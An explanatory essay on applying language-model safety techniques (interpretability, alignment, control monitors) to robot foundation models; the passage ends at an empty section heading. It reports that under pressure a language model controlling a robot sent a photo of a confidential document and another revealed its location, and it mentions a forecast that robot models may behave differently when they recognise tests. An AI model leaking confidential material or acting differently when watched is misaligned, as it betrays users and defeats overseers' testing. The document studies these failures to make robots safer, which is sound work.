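# Applying language-model safety techniques to robots: interpretability, alignment and control

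## How foundation models run robots

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that controls a robot. Some plan the robot's steps, some generate its movements, and some do both. Most are derived from the language models behind chatbots. Developers take a network that already relates text to images and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Foundation models are attractive for their generality, since a robot with one can take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt it in a room that nobody arranged for the purpose. A conventional factory robot repeats one motion that an engineer programmed. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that around five million robots are in use, most of them single-purpose machines of this kind.

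Robot models and chatbots share an origin, which is also why safety researchers hope that tools built for chatbots can be reused on robots. Whether a tool carries over depends a good deal on which part of the robot it is applied to, so this section describes the parts first.

### From a request to a motor current

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table. The request goes first to the planner, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text). Google DeepMind calls its planner an embodied reasoning model. The current stand-alone version is related to the company's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The planner accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move anything by itself. It uses images of the table to generate a first step, such as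 "put the blue mug in the sink", and passes that step on. In the 2025 generation, the planner passed on each step as a sentence in plain language (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction sentence into robot movements. It also receives proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint positions. It outputs numbers that specify where each joint or the hand should go next.

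Those numbers are targets, and a low-level controller has to reach them without tipping the robot over. This software turns commanded movements into motor currents and enforces force and speed limits. It is conventional on a fixed arm, but engineers often add a learned layer for balance on a humanoid. *CLIFT* (2026), for example, ran Google DeepMind's on-device VLA on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The VLA supplies target joint angles for the arms and hands, but only a walking velocity and a heading for the legs. A separate controller, trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), works out what every joint must do to keep the robot upright.

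Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that monitors the robot as it acts. The planner detects success or failure from raw video feeds instead of still snapshots, so it can catch a failure halfway through a step. If the mug slips, the planner can issue the step again. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports task sequences lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions.

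The levels run at very different speeds. A planner typically issues a new step every few seconds or more slowly. A VLA produces new movements between about twice a second and once every second or two, though some designs are much faster. The controller updates hundreds of times a second, often a thousand. Figure, a humanoid robot company, has published unusually specific rates for its Helix models. In the first version, the vision-language part updates 7 to 9 times a second and the network that generates movement updates 200 times. Helix 02, in January 2026, added a balance network that updates 1,000 times a second.

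The VLA can be slow because it issues an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, before its next observation. Chunks make motion smoother and hide a large network's computing time, but they also delay the VLA's response to changes around the robot. In the *CLIFT* set-up, each chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, and the VLA replans only once the robot has finished it. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 80 centimetres in that time. If a child reaches across the table just after a chunk begins, the VLA will not react until the chunk ends, and any faster reaction has to come from another part of the system.

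### How engineers make a VLA

Engineers start with a vision-language model that has already learned from web-scale text and images what a mug looks like and what "next to the sink" means. They then collect demonstrations by having a person teleoperate the robot, moving its arms remotely through a task, while the system records the camera images, joint readings and commands. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the person's commands from the images and the task instruction. The model learns to imitate the operator's actions, but the basic method doesn't teach it the reasons for them, such as why the operator slowed down near a glass.

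A language model outputs words, but a robot needs continuous quantities, so designers have to convert one into the other. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, represents movements as text. It divides the range of each movement dimension (forward, sideways, up, three rotations, the gripper) into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, the unit of text that a language model processes and generates. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024 by a team led by Stanford researchers, reuses the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary as movement codes. A single movement is then a sequence of seven tokens. If one dimension spans 10 centimetres, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, which is precise enough for most household work. The drawback is that generating the tokens one after another is slow.

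The π series from the company Physical Intelligence takes a different route. Its first model, π0, attaches an action expert to the vision-language model: a separate, smaller set of weights that generates continuous movements instead of tokens. It learns by flow matching. Take a chunk of movements $A$ from a demonstration and a chunk of pure random noise $\varepsilon$, and blend them:

$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

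The expert learns to predict the direction from noise to demonstration, $A - \varepsilon$, given the blend, the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. When the robot runs, the expert starts from fresh noise ($\tau = 0$) and takes ten small steps, each in the direction it predicts, to reach a usable chunk. Each chunk from π0 contains 50 movements. Robots that take 50 commands a second carry out 25 of them, half a second's worth, before π0 computes a new chunk.

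The two designs give safety researchers different things to inspect. OpenVLA outputs movements using the same vocabulary as words, whereas the last stage of π0 has no vocabulary.

Demonstrations are expensive, so developers look for substitutes. *HuGe* (2026) trains humanoids largely on first-person video recorded by people, and adds robot data to fit the skills to the machine. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials for its newest models from a scene captured by real cameras.

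Some systems choose movements without generating text first. *HuGe* distinguishes VLAs from world-action models, which build on networks that predict how a video will continue. Some related systems plan in a latent world model, which predicts a compressed numerical description of the scene instead of a picture. With Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, from 2025, for example, an operator supplies an image of the goal, the system tests many candidate sequences of movements in the model, and the robot makes the first movement of the sequence predicted to end nearest the goal. The system produces no written plan that a person could read. By contrast, some VLAs produce words as they move. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* product page describes a model that can explain its approach while it acts.

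### What the current models can do

Google DeepMind released the three Gemini Robotics 2 models on July 30, 2026. They are a large VLA, the planner, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot. The main advance was whole-body control. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up the can, stepped over to the shelves and placed it in the bin. The success rates below are less impressive than this demonstration. They are Google DeepMind's own figures, as collected in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

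| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | from a table | 68.4% |
| | from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
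| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Simple grippers performed well, but human-like hands did not, except at unscrewing a bulb. At a success rate of 74.2% per object, a robot that gets one try at each of five objects would clear all five only about 22% of the time, if the failures are independent. The planner's ability to notice a failure and try again is therefore very important. The robots were also slow, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that they pause over moves that a person makes without thinking.

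Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10. Parada (2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the company reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and execution 20 to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a task whose success rate doubled from 40% would still fail one time in five.

At two Mercedes-Benz plants, one in Hungary and one in Germany, Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and set them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. They succeeded 96% of the time in what Google DeepMind calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robots worked on live production lines, and the result is the best evidence so far that such a system can work outside the laboratory. However, they did only one repetitive task,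 after several weeks of extra training, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at the company, said that the remaining 4% would be difficult to eliminate, and Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, said that developers must choose between maximum accuracy in particular scenarios and a wide range of tasks. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements in a working day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes.

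The models are weakest at generalizing beyond their training, especially to new movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives progress scores for the 2025 model, where 1 is a finished task and partial completion earns partial credit. The model scored 0.83 in conditions like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instruction was new, and 0.54 when the task needed unfamiliar movements. This is roughly what one would expect if pretraining on the web teaches models about objects and words but very little about how to move.

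Other developers have converged on similar designs. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, a 2026 release with open weights, joins a vision-language model to a separate network that generates action chunks. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that letting its π*0.6 model learn from its own practice more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. The company followed it with π0.7 in 2026. Each company chooses its own tasks and defines success differently, so the published percentages are not a sound basis for ranking these models.

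Models also differ in where they run. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a network delay to each command, and developers reach the stand-alone planner through an online interface. Figure runs Helix on computers inside the robot, and GR00T is small enough to run there too. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 also runs locally, and a team can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data. The trade-off is lower reliability. After the most training data tested, it reached 53.3% on the SO101 arm and 75.6% on a Dexmate robot, against 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). The card also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

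### Three families of safety work

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network between its input and its output. As a language model processes a sentence, each neuron produces a number, its activation, and researchers look for patterns in these numbers that track a concept. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the pattern and observe the effect on the output. The same operation can serve as a safety tool called activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, without retraining. These methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T but not for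 models they can reach only through an online interface.

Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people intend. The standard method for chatbots is to have people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and then to train the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. Developers may also write a constitution, a list of principles that the model receives with each request or learns to follow in training. A planner reads and writes text, so both methods apply to it almost unchanged. A VLA outputs movements, so the comparisons have to be between movements instead of written answers.

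Control, in the AI safety sense, means measures that limit harm even if the model is mistaken or misaligned. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the approach in 2023 for models that write code. A weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger, untrusted one, and people review a limited number of suspicious cases. On a robot, the counterparts are the runtime monitor, which watches the running machine and raises an alarm, and the safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one before it reaches the motors. The name is unfortunate because control engineering is a much older discipline, concerned with making a machine follow a commanded path. A robot can follow its path to the millimetre without having any measures to limit the harm from a bad plan.

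### Action safety and semantic safety

A robot can cause harm by failing at either action safety or semantic safety. Action safety means respecting physical limits by avoiding collisions and excessive force or speed. Semantic safety means doing the right thing in context. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove stays within its physical limits but may start a house fire. A robot that chooses the right glass for the right person but hits them in the mouth with it has failed at action safety.

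Engineers can write much of action safety as inequalities over quantities that sensors measure, and the low-level controller can check them many times a second. Semantic safety requires knowing what toys and stoves are, which the planner does and the controller doesn't. Google DeepMind accordingly recommends pairing its on-device VLA with an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, leaving collisions, balance and force to low-level controllers, and adding hardware-specific safety mechanisms. This division is sensible, but it relies heavily on the planner, and the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 forbids safety-critical uses, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which would seem to include a kitchen with a hot stove and a person in it.

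## Which assumptions of language-model safety fail on a robot

Safety methods for chatbots depend partly on facts about chatbots that their designers rarely had to state. A filter that blocks dangerous answers, for example, depends on the danger being visible in the text and on having time to check the text before the user sees it. Anyone reusing the filter on a robot should first list such assumptions, then check each one at the level where the filter will sit, whether that is the planner, the VLA or the action expert. Seven assumptions matter for most methods.

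### The seven assumptions

Most chatbot methods assume that language goes in and language comes out. The planner comes close to this, but much of its input is camera images, and a filter that reads only the written request misses them. "Put it down there" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the camera sees. A VLA outputs movements. Token-based VLAs still inherit the software for running language models, as Li, Yin and colleagues point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey. They also still assign a probability to every token, so the probability of a seven-token movement $a$, given the observation $o$ and the instruction $l$, is a simple product:

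$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = \prod_{i=1}^{7} p(a_i \mid a_{<i}, o, l).$$

Several chatbot training methods need the probability that the model assigns to an output, because they raise the probability of preferred outputs and lower that of rejected ones. An action expert that uses flow matching doesn't supply this probability directly. Engineers would have to change the training method or calculate how the learned flow stretches and compresses the space of possible movements as it generates one, which takes a lot of computation.

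Developers can usually judge a chatbot's answer by reading it. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) argues that a bomb recipe is dangerous no matter who asks for it, whereas a robot pouring from a kettle uses the same tilt, flow rate and path whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter can estimate the harm of a chatbot's answer $y$ as a function $h(y)$, but for a movement $a$ it needs $h(a, s)$, where $s$ is the state of the room, which it can only estimate from the sensors. Barez's contrast is slightly overstated, since some questions to chatbots are also dangerous only from certain people. But a conversation usually contains much of the context needed to judge it, and a list of joint angles contains almost none. Even a perfect view of the room may not be enough, because someone who breaks a rib by pressing on a chest may be saving a life. Some harm also happens only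 after the movement is over. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety research lab called Convergent Robotics, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler.

When a chatbot refuses, nothing happens, and that is normally acceptable. A planner can refuse in the same way before the robot starts to move. But a robot that does nothing halfway through a task may cause an accident, for example if it is holding something hot or has one foot off the floor. A basic vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot refuse, because all its outputs are movement targets.

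Chatbot methods also assume that there is time for review. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested how well language models control simulated bodies directly, in tasks that included balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air with flippers. The researchers paused the simulator between calls to the model, because slow reactions alone would otherwise have made many runs fail. A robot's physical surroundings can't be paused, and a large language model that reviews another model's movements faces the same delay. Review by people is harder still. Suppose a VLA issues a chunk of actions every half second for eight hours, and a monitor refers 1% of the chunks to a person. At 20 seconds per review, the robot would wait more than three hours for 576 reviews. If the person instead reviewed 1% of the planner's steps, with one step every ten seconds, there would be about 29 reviews and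 ten minutes of waiting.

Developers can undo much of what a language model does, such as deleting a file. No content filter can undo a cut from a surgical tool, as Li and colleagues note. The difference is one of degree, because a leaked password can't be recalled either, and a robot can easily retrieve a mug it put on the wrong shelf. It would make sense to sort a robot's actions by whether they can be reversed, and to reserve slow checks for those that can't, such as pouring, cutting and letting go of an object. Withdrawing a faulty model is also harder when it runs on robots. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while keeping the robots permanently connected to a network creates security and privacy risks.

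The sixth assumption is that a model receives the same inputs in testing as in use. A developer can replay a real conversation to a chatbot, which then receives exactly what a user would send. A robot tested in a simulator receives only an approximation of what it would sense in a real kitchen. Each movement also changes what the camera sees next, so a recording of a real robot running one model cannot show what would have followed another model's movement. Errors accumulate for the same reason. A slightly misplaced hand produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which makes the next error more likely.

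Finally, chatbot methods rely on plentiful data. Li and colleagues report that RT-1, a Google model from 2022, learned from over 130,000 demonstrations, which took 13 robots 17 months to collect, or roughly 20 per robot per day. The Open X-Embodiment collection pools about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions, which is large for robotics but tiny compared with the text used to train language models. Probably very few of these demonstrations show a near-accident, since the operators were trying to do the task well, and it would be unethical to injure someone to obtain an example. Comparing movements is also laborious, because someone has to run the robot to see how each one turns out.

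The table shows where the assumptions behind common methods hold.

| Method | What it assumes | Planner | Token-based VLA | Action expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Harm shows in the words | Partly: it can read the plan but not the scene | Fails: tokens stand for movements | Fails: no tokens |
| Refusal | Doing nothing is safe | Holds before the robot moves | Fails during a movement | Fails during a movement |
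| Constitution | The model can read a rule and tell when it applies | Holds if the planner perceives the scene correctly | Doubtful: training rewards imitation, not following rules | Fails: it can act on a rule only through the rest of the VLA |
| Preference training | Judges can compare outputs cheaply | Holds | Partly: probabilities available, comparisons expensive | Partly: needs a different objective, comparisons expensive |
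| Probes and activation steering | Open internals and labelled examples | Holds for open models | Partly: examples scarce | Uncertain: no vocabulary to help label the activations |
| Review by a second model | Time to judge before the act | Often holds between steps | Only between chunks, if the reviewer is fast | Only between chunks, if the reviewer is fast |
| Review by a person | The system can wait | Holds before a task, sometimes between steps | Fails | Fails |
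| Tests on recorded inputs | Tests match use | Partly: works for single steps | Fails over a whole task | Fails over a whole task |

Methods applied to the planner are the most likely to work on a robot. Methods that depend on readable text can't be used at the levels below the planner, where there is no such text. Preference training and activation steering fail for practical reasons, such as scarce data, which researchers may be able to fix.

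### A hot pan and a child

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a pan from the stove to the table while a child plays nearby. The goal of making the robot safe around children is too vague to match with a method, so it helps to split the danger into separate hazards.

| Hazard | Level where it arises | Candidate method |
|---|---|---|
| The robot treats the hot pan as cold | Planner | A written rule that any pan from the stove counts as hot; a thermal camera |
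| The route passes close to the child | Planner | Rules derived from the scene, with a check of the plan against them |
| The hand swings or tilts the pan | VLA, including any action expert | Preference training on movements; activation steering |
| The child runs into the path during a chunk | VLA, between observations | A runtime monitor with its own sensors; a safety filter |
| A sudden stop spills the contents | Low-level controller | A stopping procedure for a hand that carries a load |
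| The pan ends up within the child's reach | Planner | A rule about where hot objects may stand; a check after the step |

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, a candidate method for choosing the route. RoboGuard first reasons about the scene to produce safety rules, then constructs a plan that obeys them. Here it might produce the rule "keep the pan two metres from the child" and then send the robot around the other side of the table. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar concern, that a robot may need to move differently through the same hallway when it is crowded or in an emergency.

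Both approaches depend on the robot perceiving the hazard, and an ordinary camera does not measure temperature. Safe-Night VLA, described by Li and colleagues, addresses this by adding thermal and depth images to a VLA. Its developers kept the pretrained part fixed and trained only the part that produces actions. The written rule in the table is a cruder remedy, and it will sometimes make the robot carry a cold pan more carefully than necessary.

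The running child is mainly a problem of timing. If the child approaches at speed $v_c$, the pan moves towards the child at speed $v_r$, and the robot takes time $t$ to react, the gap shrinks by

$$d = (v_c + v_r)\,t$$

before the robot even begins to brake. With a child at 1 metre per second, a hand at 0.5 and the 1.6-second chunk from *CLIFT*, the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres. A separate monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second cuts this to 15 centimetres. No improvement in the planner's understanding of children would do the same.

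The last hazard listed is the opposite case. The robot sets the pan down gently at the edge of the table and leaves, and a minute later the child pulls on the handle. The robot didn't touch anyone or exceed any limit, so a filter that checks force, speed and distance would have allowed every command.

### The Butter-Bench case

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The model chose one high-level action at a time, such as driving to a point on a map or taking a photograph, so the robot needed no VLA. In a separate safety test, the researchers pressured models to reveal a clearly confidential document on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of the laptop. GPT-5 avoided sharing pictures but gave the laptop's location.

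*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute by its founders, Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, gives the Claude result considerable weight. Because the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, Häon and Stocking infer that its training instilled a shallow restriction that can break down in other contexts. This may be right, but the evidence is thin. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that Claude may not have understood that the material was confidential, and Claude's message described the screen as what looked like an email inbox. If so, the failure was in perception, and more training in discretion would not have fixed it. Sharrock and colleagues quote a single exchange with Claude and give no failure rate, and the models date from 2025.

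A better test would give one model the same document as text in a chat, as a photograph in a chat, and through the robot's camera. If the model protected the document in both chats but revealed it when controlling the robot, that would be evidence that control of a body weakens the restriction. Butter-Bench reports no such comparison, so I'd treat the case mainly as a good reason to run one.

In the same project, a model drove a robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, but it controlled the movement poorly and the robot went over the edge. A reviewer who read only the plan would probably have approved it.

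Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers have defeated the safeguards of language-model-driven robots in tests.

### Whether transfer is worthwhile

Robotics already has its own safety engineering, which is one reason to doubt that it needs methods developed for chatbots. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that roboticists rarely assume a learned policy will always behave correctly, and argues that strong guarantees often require separating capability from safety. A force limit, for example, works the same way whatever produced the command. This is the right kind of protection for the child who runs into the pan's path, but it does nothing about the pan at the edge of the table. Alt and colleagues add that existing standards aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force,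 so most tasks that need contact currently require fences or similar equipment. Self-driving cars are the best precedent for conventional methods, but their safety centres on avoiding collisions, whereas a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch that person.

Other people expect better language models to solve the problem. This is plausible for the planner, which is a language model with cameras. On Butter-Bench, the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40% of the tasks, while Google DeepMind's specialised robot planner of the time completed 27%. This is only slight support, since the gap is four runs out of 30. The argument is weaker for a VLA, which learns its movements from demonstrations. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also argues that a model can bypass any safety measure built into it, so nothing stops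 the movement when the model is wrong. Waiting for better language models is also risky. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that robots that handle objects reliably could arrive before language models can advance robotics research on their own.

The institute argues that transfer is tractable and neglected. Häon and Stocking use "tractable" to mean that researchers can easily identify useful directions and make progress on them, not that a full solution is near. They point to early results in steering VLAs, generating constitutions for robots and extending classic safety analysis beyond collisions. These results show that transfer can produce papers, but not that it makes robots safer, and they concede in the white paper that many interpretability techniques may not work on diffusion-based action experts. To show neglect, they compare $18.7 billion raised by robot model and humanoid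 companies with dedicated safety funding that "rounds to zero". The comparison is lopsided because it counts everything the companies raised but leaves out their own safety work. The institute is also asking for donations. Still, the claim of neglect is probably right, and would hold even if the figures were far off.

A more pessimistic view is that neither chatbot safety methods nor conventional robot safety methods transfer intact. Chatbot safety relies on faithful tests, sandboxes and rollback, which are only approximate on a robot. Conventional robot safety relies on knowing the state of the room and its hazards, but a foundation model works in rooms whose hazards nobody has listed. The check above supports both claims. But methods that don't transfer intact can still be useful, and Häon and Stocking could accept nearly all of this view. The disagreement is over how much each method needs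 to change, which only experiments can settle. Some who hold this view also treat collision safety as solved, but the example of the running child suggests that it isn't fully solved.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science Robotics*, calls for layered safeguards that take account of context. According to Penn Engineering, it proposes explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss 10% of hazards will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent. If all three rely on the planner to detect that the pan is hot, and the planner fails to do so 5% of the time, together they will miss the hazard at least 5% of the time. Barez, a co-author, therefore wants some layers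 that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These layers can also block safe actions. For example, a strict zone would stop the robot from handing someone a cup.

Alt and colleagues agree with Häon and Stocking that the problem is important, but they put more weight on new methods and on red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, with real robots from the start. They expect advanced robot models to recognise simulations as tests and behave differently in them. They base this forecast on the behaviour of language models and cite no robot that has done it. Even if this forecast is wrong, hardware tests are useful because simulators get contact and friction wrong. But these tests are slow and cannot include the most dangerous cases. Alt and colleagues say they would see less need for special safety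 methods inside the model if strong physical skills emerged from training on text alone, though they would still want dedicated ways to monitor robots and specify safe behaviour.

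## Finding what a robot model represents internally

When a household robot carries a hot pan too close to a child, video of the incident doesn't show why. The model may have failed to detect the child, failed to retain the instruction to keep away, or registered both but still repeated a route from its training data. Each fault needs a different repair. Interpretability researchers have three main tools for telling these faults apart, all of which require access to the model's internals.

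A VLA processes its input as a sequence of positions, each holding a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming movement. At every layer, the network computes an activation vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, for each position. Most of the studies below examine π0.5, the successor to π0. Its vision-language part, PaliGemma, and its action expert have 18 layers each, numbered 0 to 17. The vectors have $d = 2{,}048$ numbers in PaliGemma and $d = 1{,}024$ in the action expert.

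### Three tools

A linear probe tests whether the activations predict a property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether π0.5 represents the mug's position. She runs the robot through many episodes, saves $h$ at one layer, and notes the mug's true position $y$ each time. The probe's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b.$$

She chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the squared error on the saved examples, usually with a penalty on large weights, and then tests the probe on episodes she left out. For a category such as "mug or bowl", a logistic function turns the same weighted sum into a probability. A simulator can supply the labels automatically because it records where every object is, but on a real robot someone has to provide them. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that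 earlier researchers decoded object positions and actions from OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy at most layers. However, if the mug always stands beside the same toaster, a probe meant to detect the mug may detect the toaster instead.

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few ingredients, which researchers call features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the reason for it: a VLA represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. The autoencoder tries to separate them:

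$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W^\top z + b.$$

$W$ has one row per feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped responding. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used $k = 64$ and up to eight features per coordinate. The autoencoder for the expert of π0.5 has 8,192 features, of which at most 64 are active at any position. Each autoencoder was trained on 500,000 vectors, collected from only about 10,000 passes through the model. A person then watches the moments when a feature is most active and tries to name it, which is the laborious part.

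Activation patching tests what causes an action. The researcher runs the model with "pick up the mug" and again with "pick up the bowl", and saves the activations from both runs. She then repeats the bowl run but overwrites the activations at one layer with those from the mug run. If the arm now goes to the mug, that layer carries information that decides where the arm goes. Let $M$ be a score for the model's output, such as the error of its predicted movement. The effect of layer $\ell$ is then

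$$E(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{mug}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{bowl}}\big),$$

where the arrow means "overwritten with". This takes an extra run for each layer. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score:

$$E(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{mug}} - a_\ell^{\text{bowl}}\big)^\top \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{bowl}}} M.$$

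It covers all the layers with two forward passes and one backward pass, but assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations.

| Tool | Question it answers on a robot | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Do the activations contain the mug's position? | Saved activations, each with a label |
| Sparse autoencoder | What else do the activations contain? | Hundreds of thousands of saved activations, and people to name the features |
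| Activation patching | Which layer sends the arm to the mug? | Pairs of runs that differ in one respect, and ideally new rollouts (attempts at the task) |

### Why decodable does not mean used

Suppose someone tells a robot to pick up the mug. A probe reads "mug" from its activations with 99% accuracy, yet the arm reaches for the bowl. A toy model with only two activations shows how both can happen. Let $h_1$ be +1 if the instruction names the mug and −1 if it names the bowl. Let $h_2$ be +1 if the table looks like those on which operators picked up the mug during training, and −1 if it looks like those on which they picked up the bowl. The mug stands 20 centimetres to the right of centre and the bowl 20 centimetres to the left, and the hand's sideways target is

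$$x = 2h_1 + 20h_2.$$

With the instruction "mug" on a table that resembles the bowl demonstrations, $x$ is −18, and the hand closes on the bowl. A probe that reads $h_1$ will still be right almost every time. Patching reveals the fault, because changing $h_1$ moves the hand only 4 centimetres, while changing $h_2$ moves it 40 centimetres, to the mug.

Grant and colleagues found something similar in five real VLAs (π0.5, SmolVLA, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs), using more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation. In every model, a probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did it in 96.7% of 30 attempts. Identifying the prompt type is a weak test, though, because telling an empty prompt from a full one is much easier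 than recovering which object the prompt named. When they decoded the goal itself from π0.5, accuracy peaked at 76.4% in PaliGemma and 66.4% in the expert.

How much the instruction matters depends on the scene. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of these results, has one set of tasks in which the scene largely reveals the task and another in which several goals are possible. With an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time on the first set and 5.8% on the second, compared with more than 90% on both with the correct prompt. With no instruction on the first set, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time, while SmolVLA failed in all 500 attempts. An earlier version of the study, which covered three models, concluded that vision "completely dominates". Grant and colleagues now say that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the image when the scene reveals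 the goal, which fits these results better.

Patching also shows that the instruction does affect what the model does when the scene allows more than one task. When the researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts. They then overwrote the activations at the instruction's positions, in a single PaliGemma layer, with averages from runs under the true instruction. Success rose to 137 of 150, close to the 139 achieved with the true instruction. An edit taken from a different task produced only 2 successes. The edits worked at layers 2 and 5, while an earlier attempt at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so the model seems to process the instruction in its early layers. Similar edits worked on every model except OpenVLA-OFT.

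Grant and colleagues' main experiment calls for more caution. They recorded the expert's activations during one task and injected them at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5 followed the recorded task's path instead of the requested one. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But they injected the activations at layers 16 and 17, the expert's last two, which overwrites nearly everything the new scene could have contributed to the movement. A replay is therefore close to what we should expect. A random vector of the same size had no such effect, which shows that disruption alone doesn't explain the replay but doesn't address the overwriting. The results for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T (57.0%) are also close to the 50% that random vectors gave on π0.5.

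They repeated the injection on a real UR10e arm running π0.5. The arm carried out the injected task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the injection. When they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, the injected arm went to the old location all 50 times, while the same policy without injection went to the new one. Uninjected runs on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that shifts the objects slightly, are better evidence that policies memorise locations. Grant and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 dropped to 0% success there and π0.5 reached at most 38%.

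Researchers disagree about where that failure arises. Huang and colleagues, who saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail in the same way on hardware, blame drift in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes find the information intact, so the fault must lie later, in the action pathway. Their evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes identified prompts, not object positions. Probing each layer from the camera onwards for the position of a moved object would be a more conclusive test.

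### How wording changes a movement

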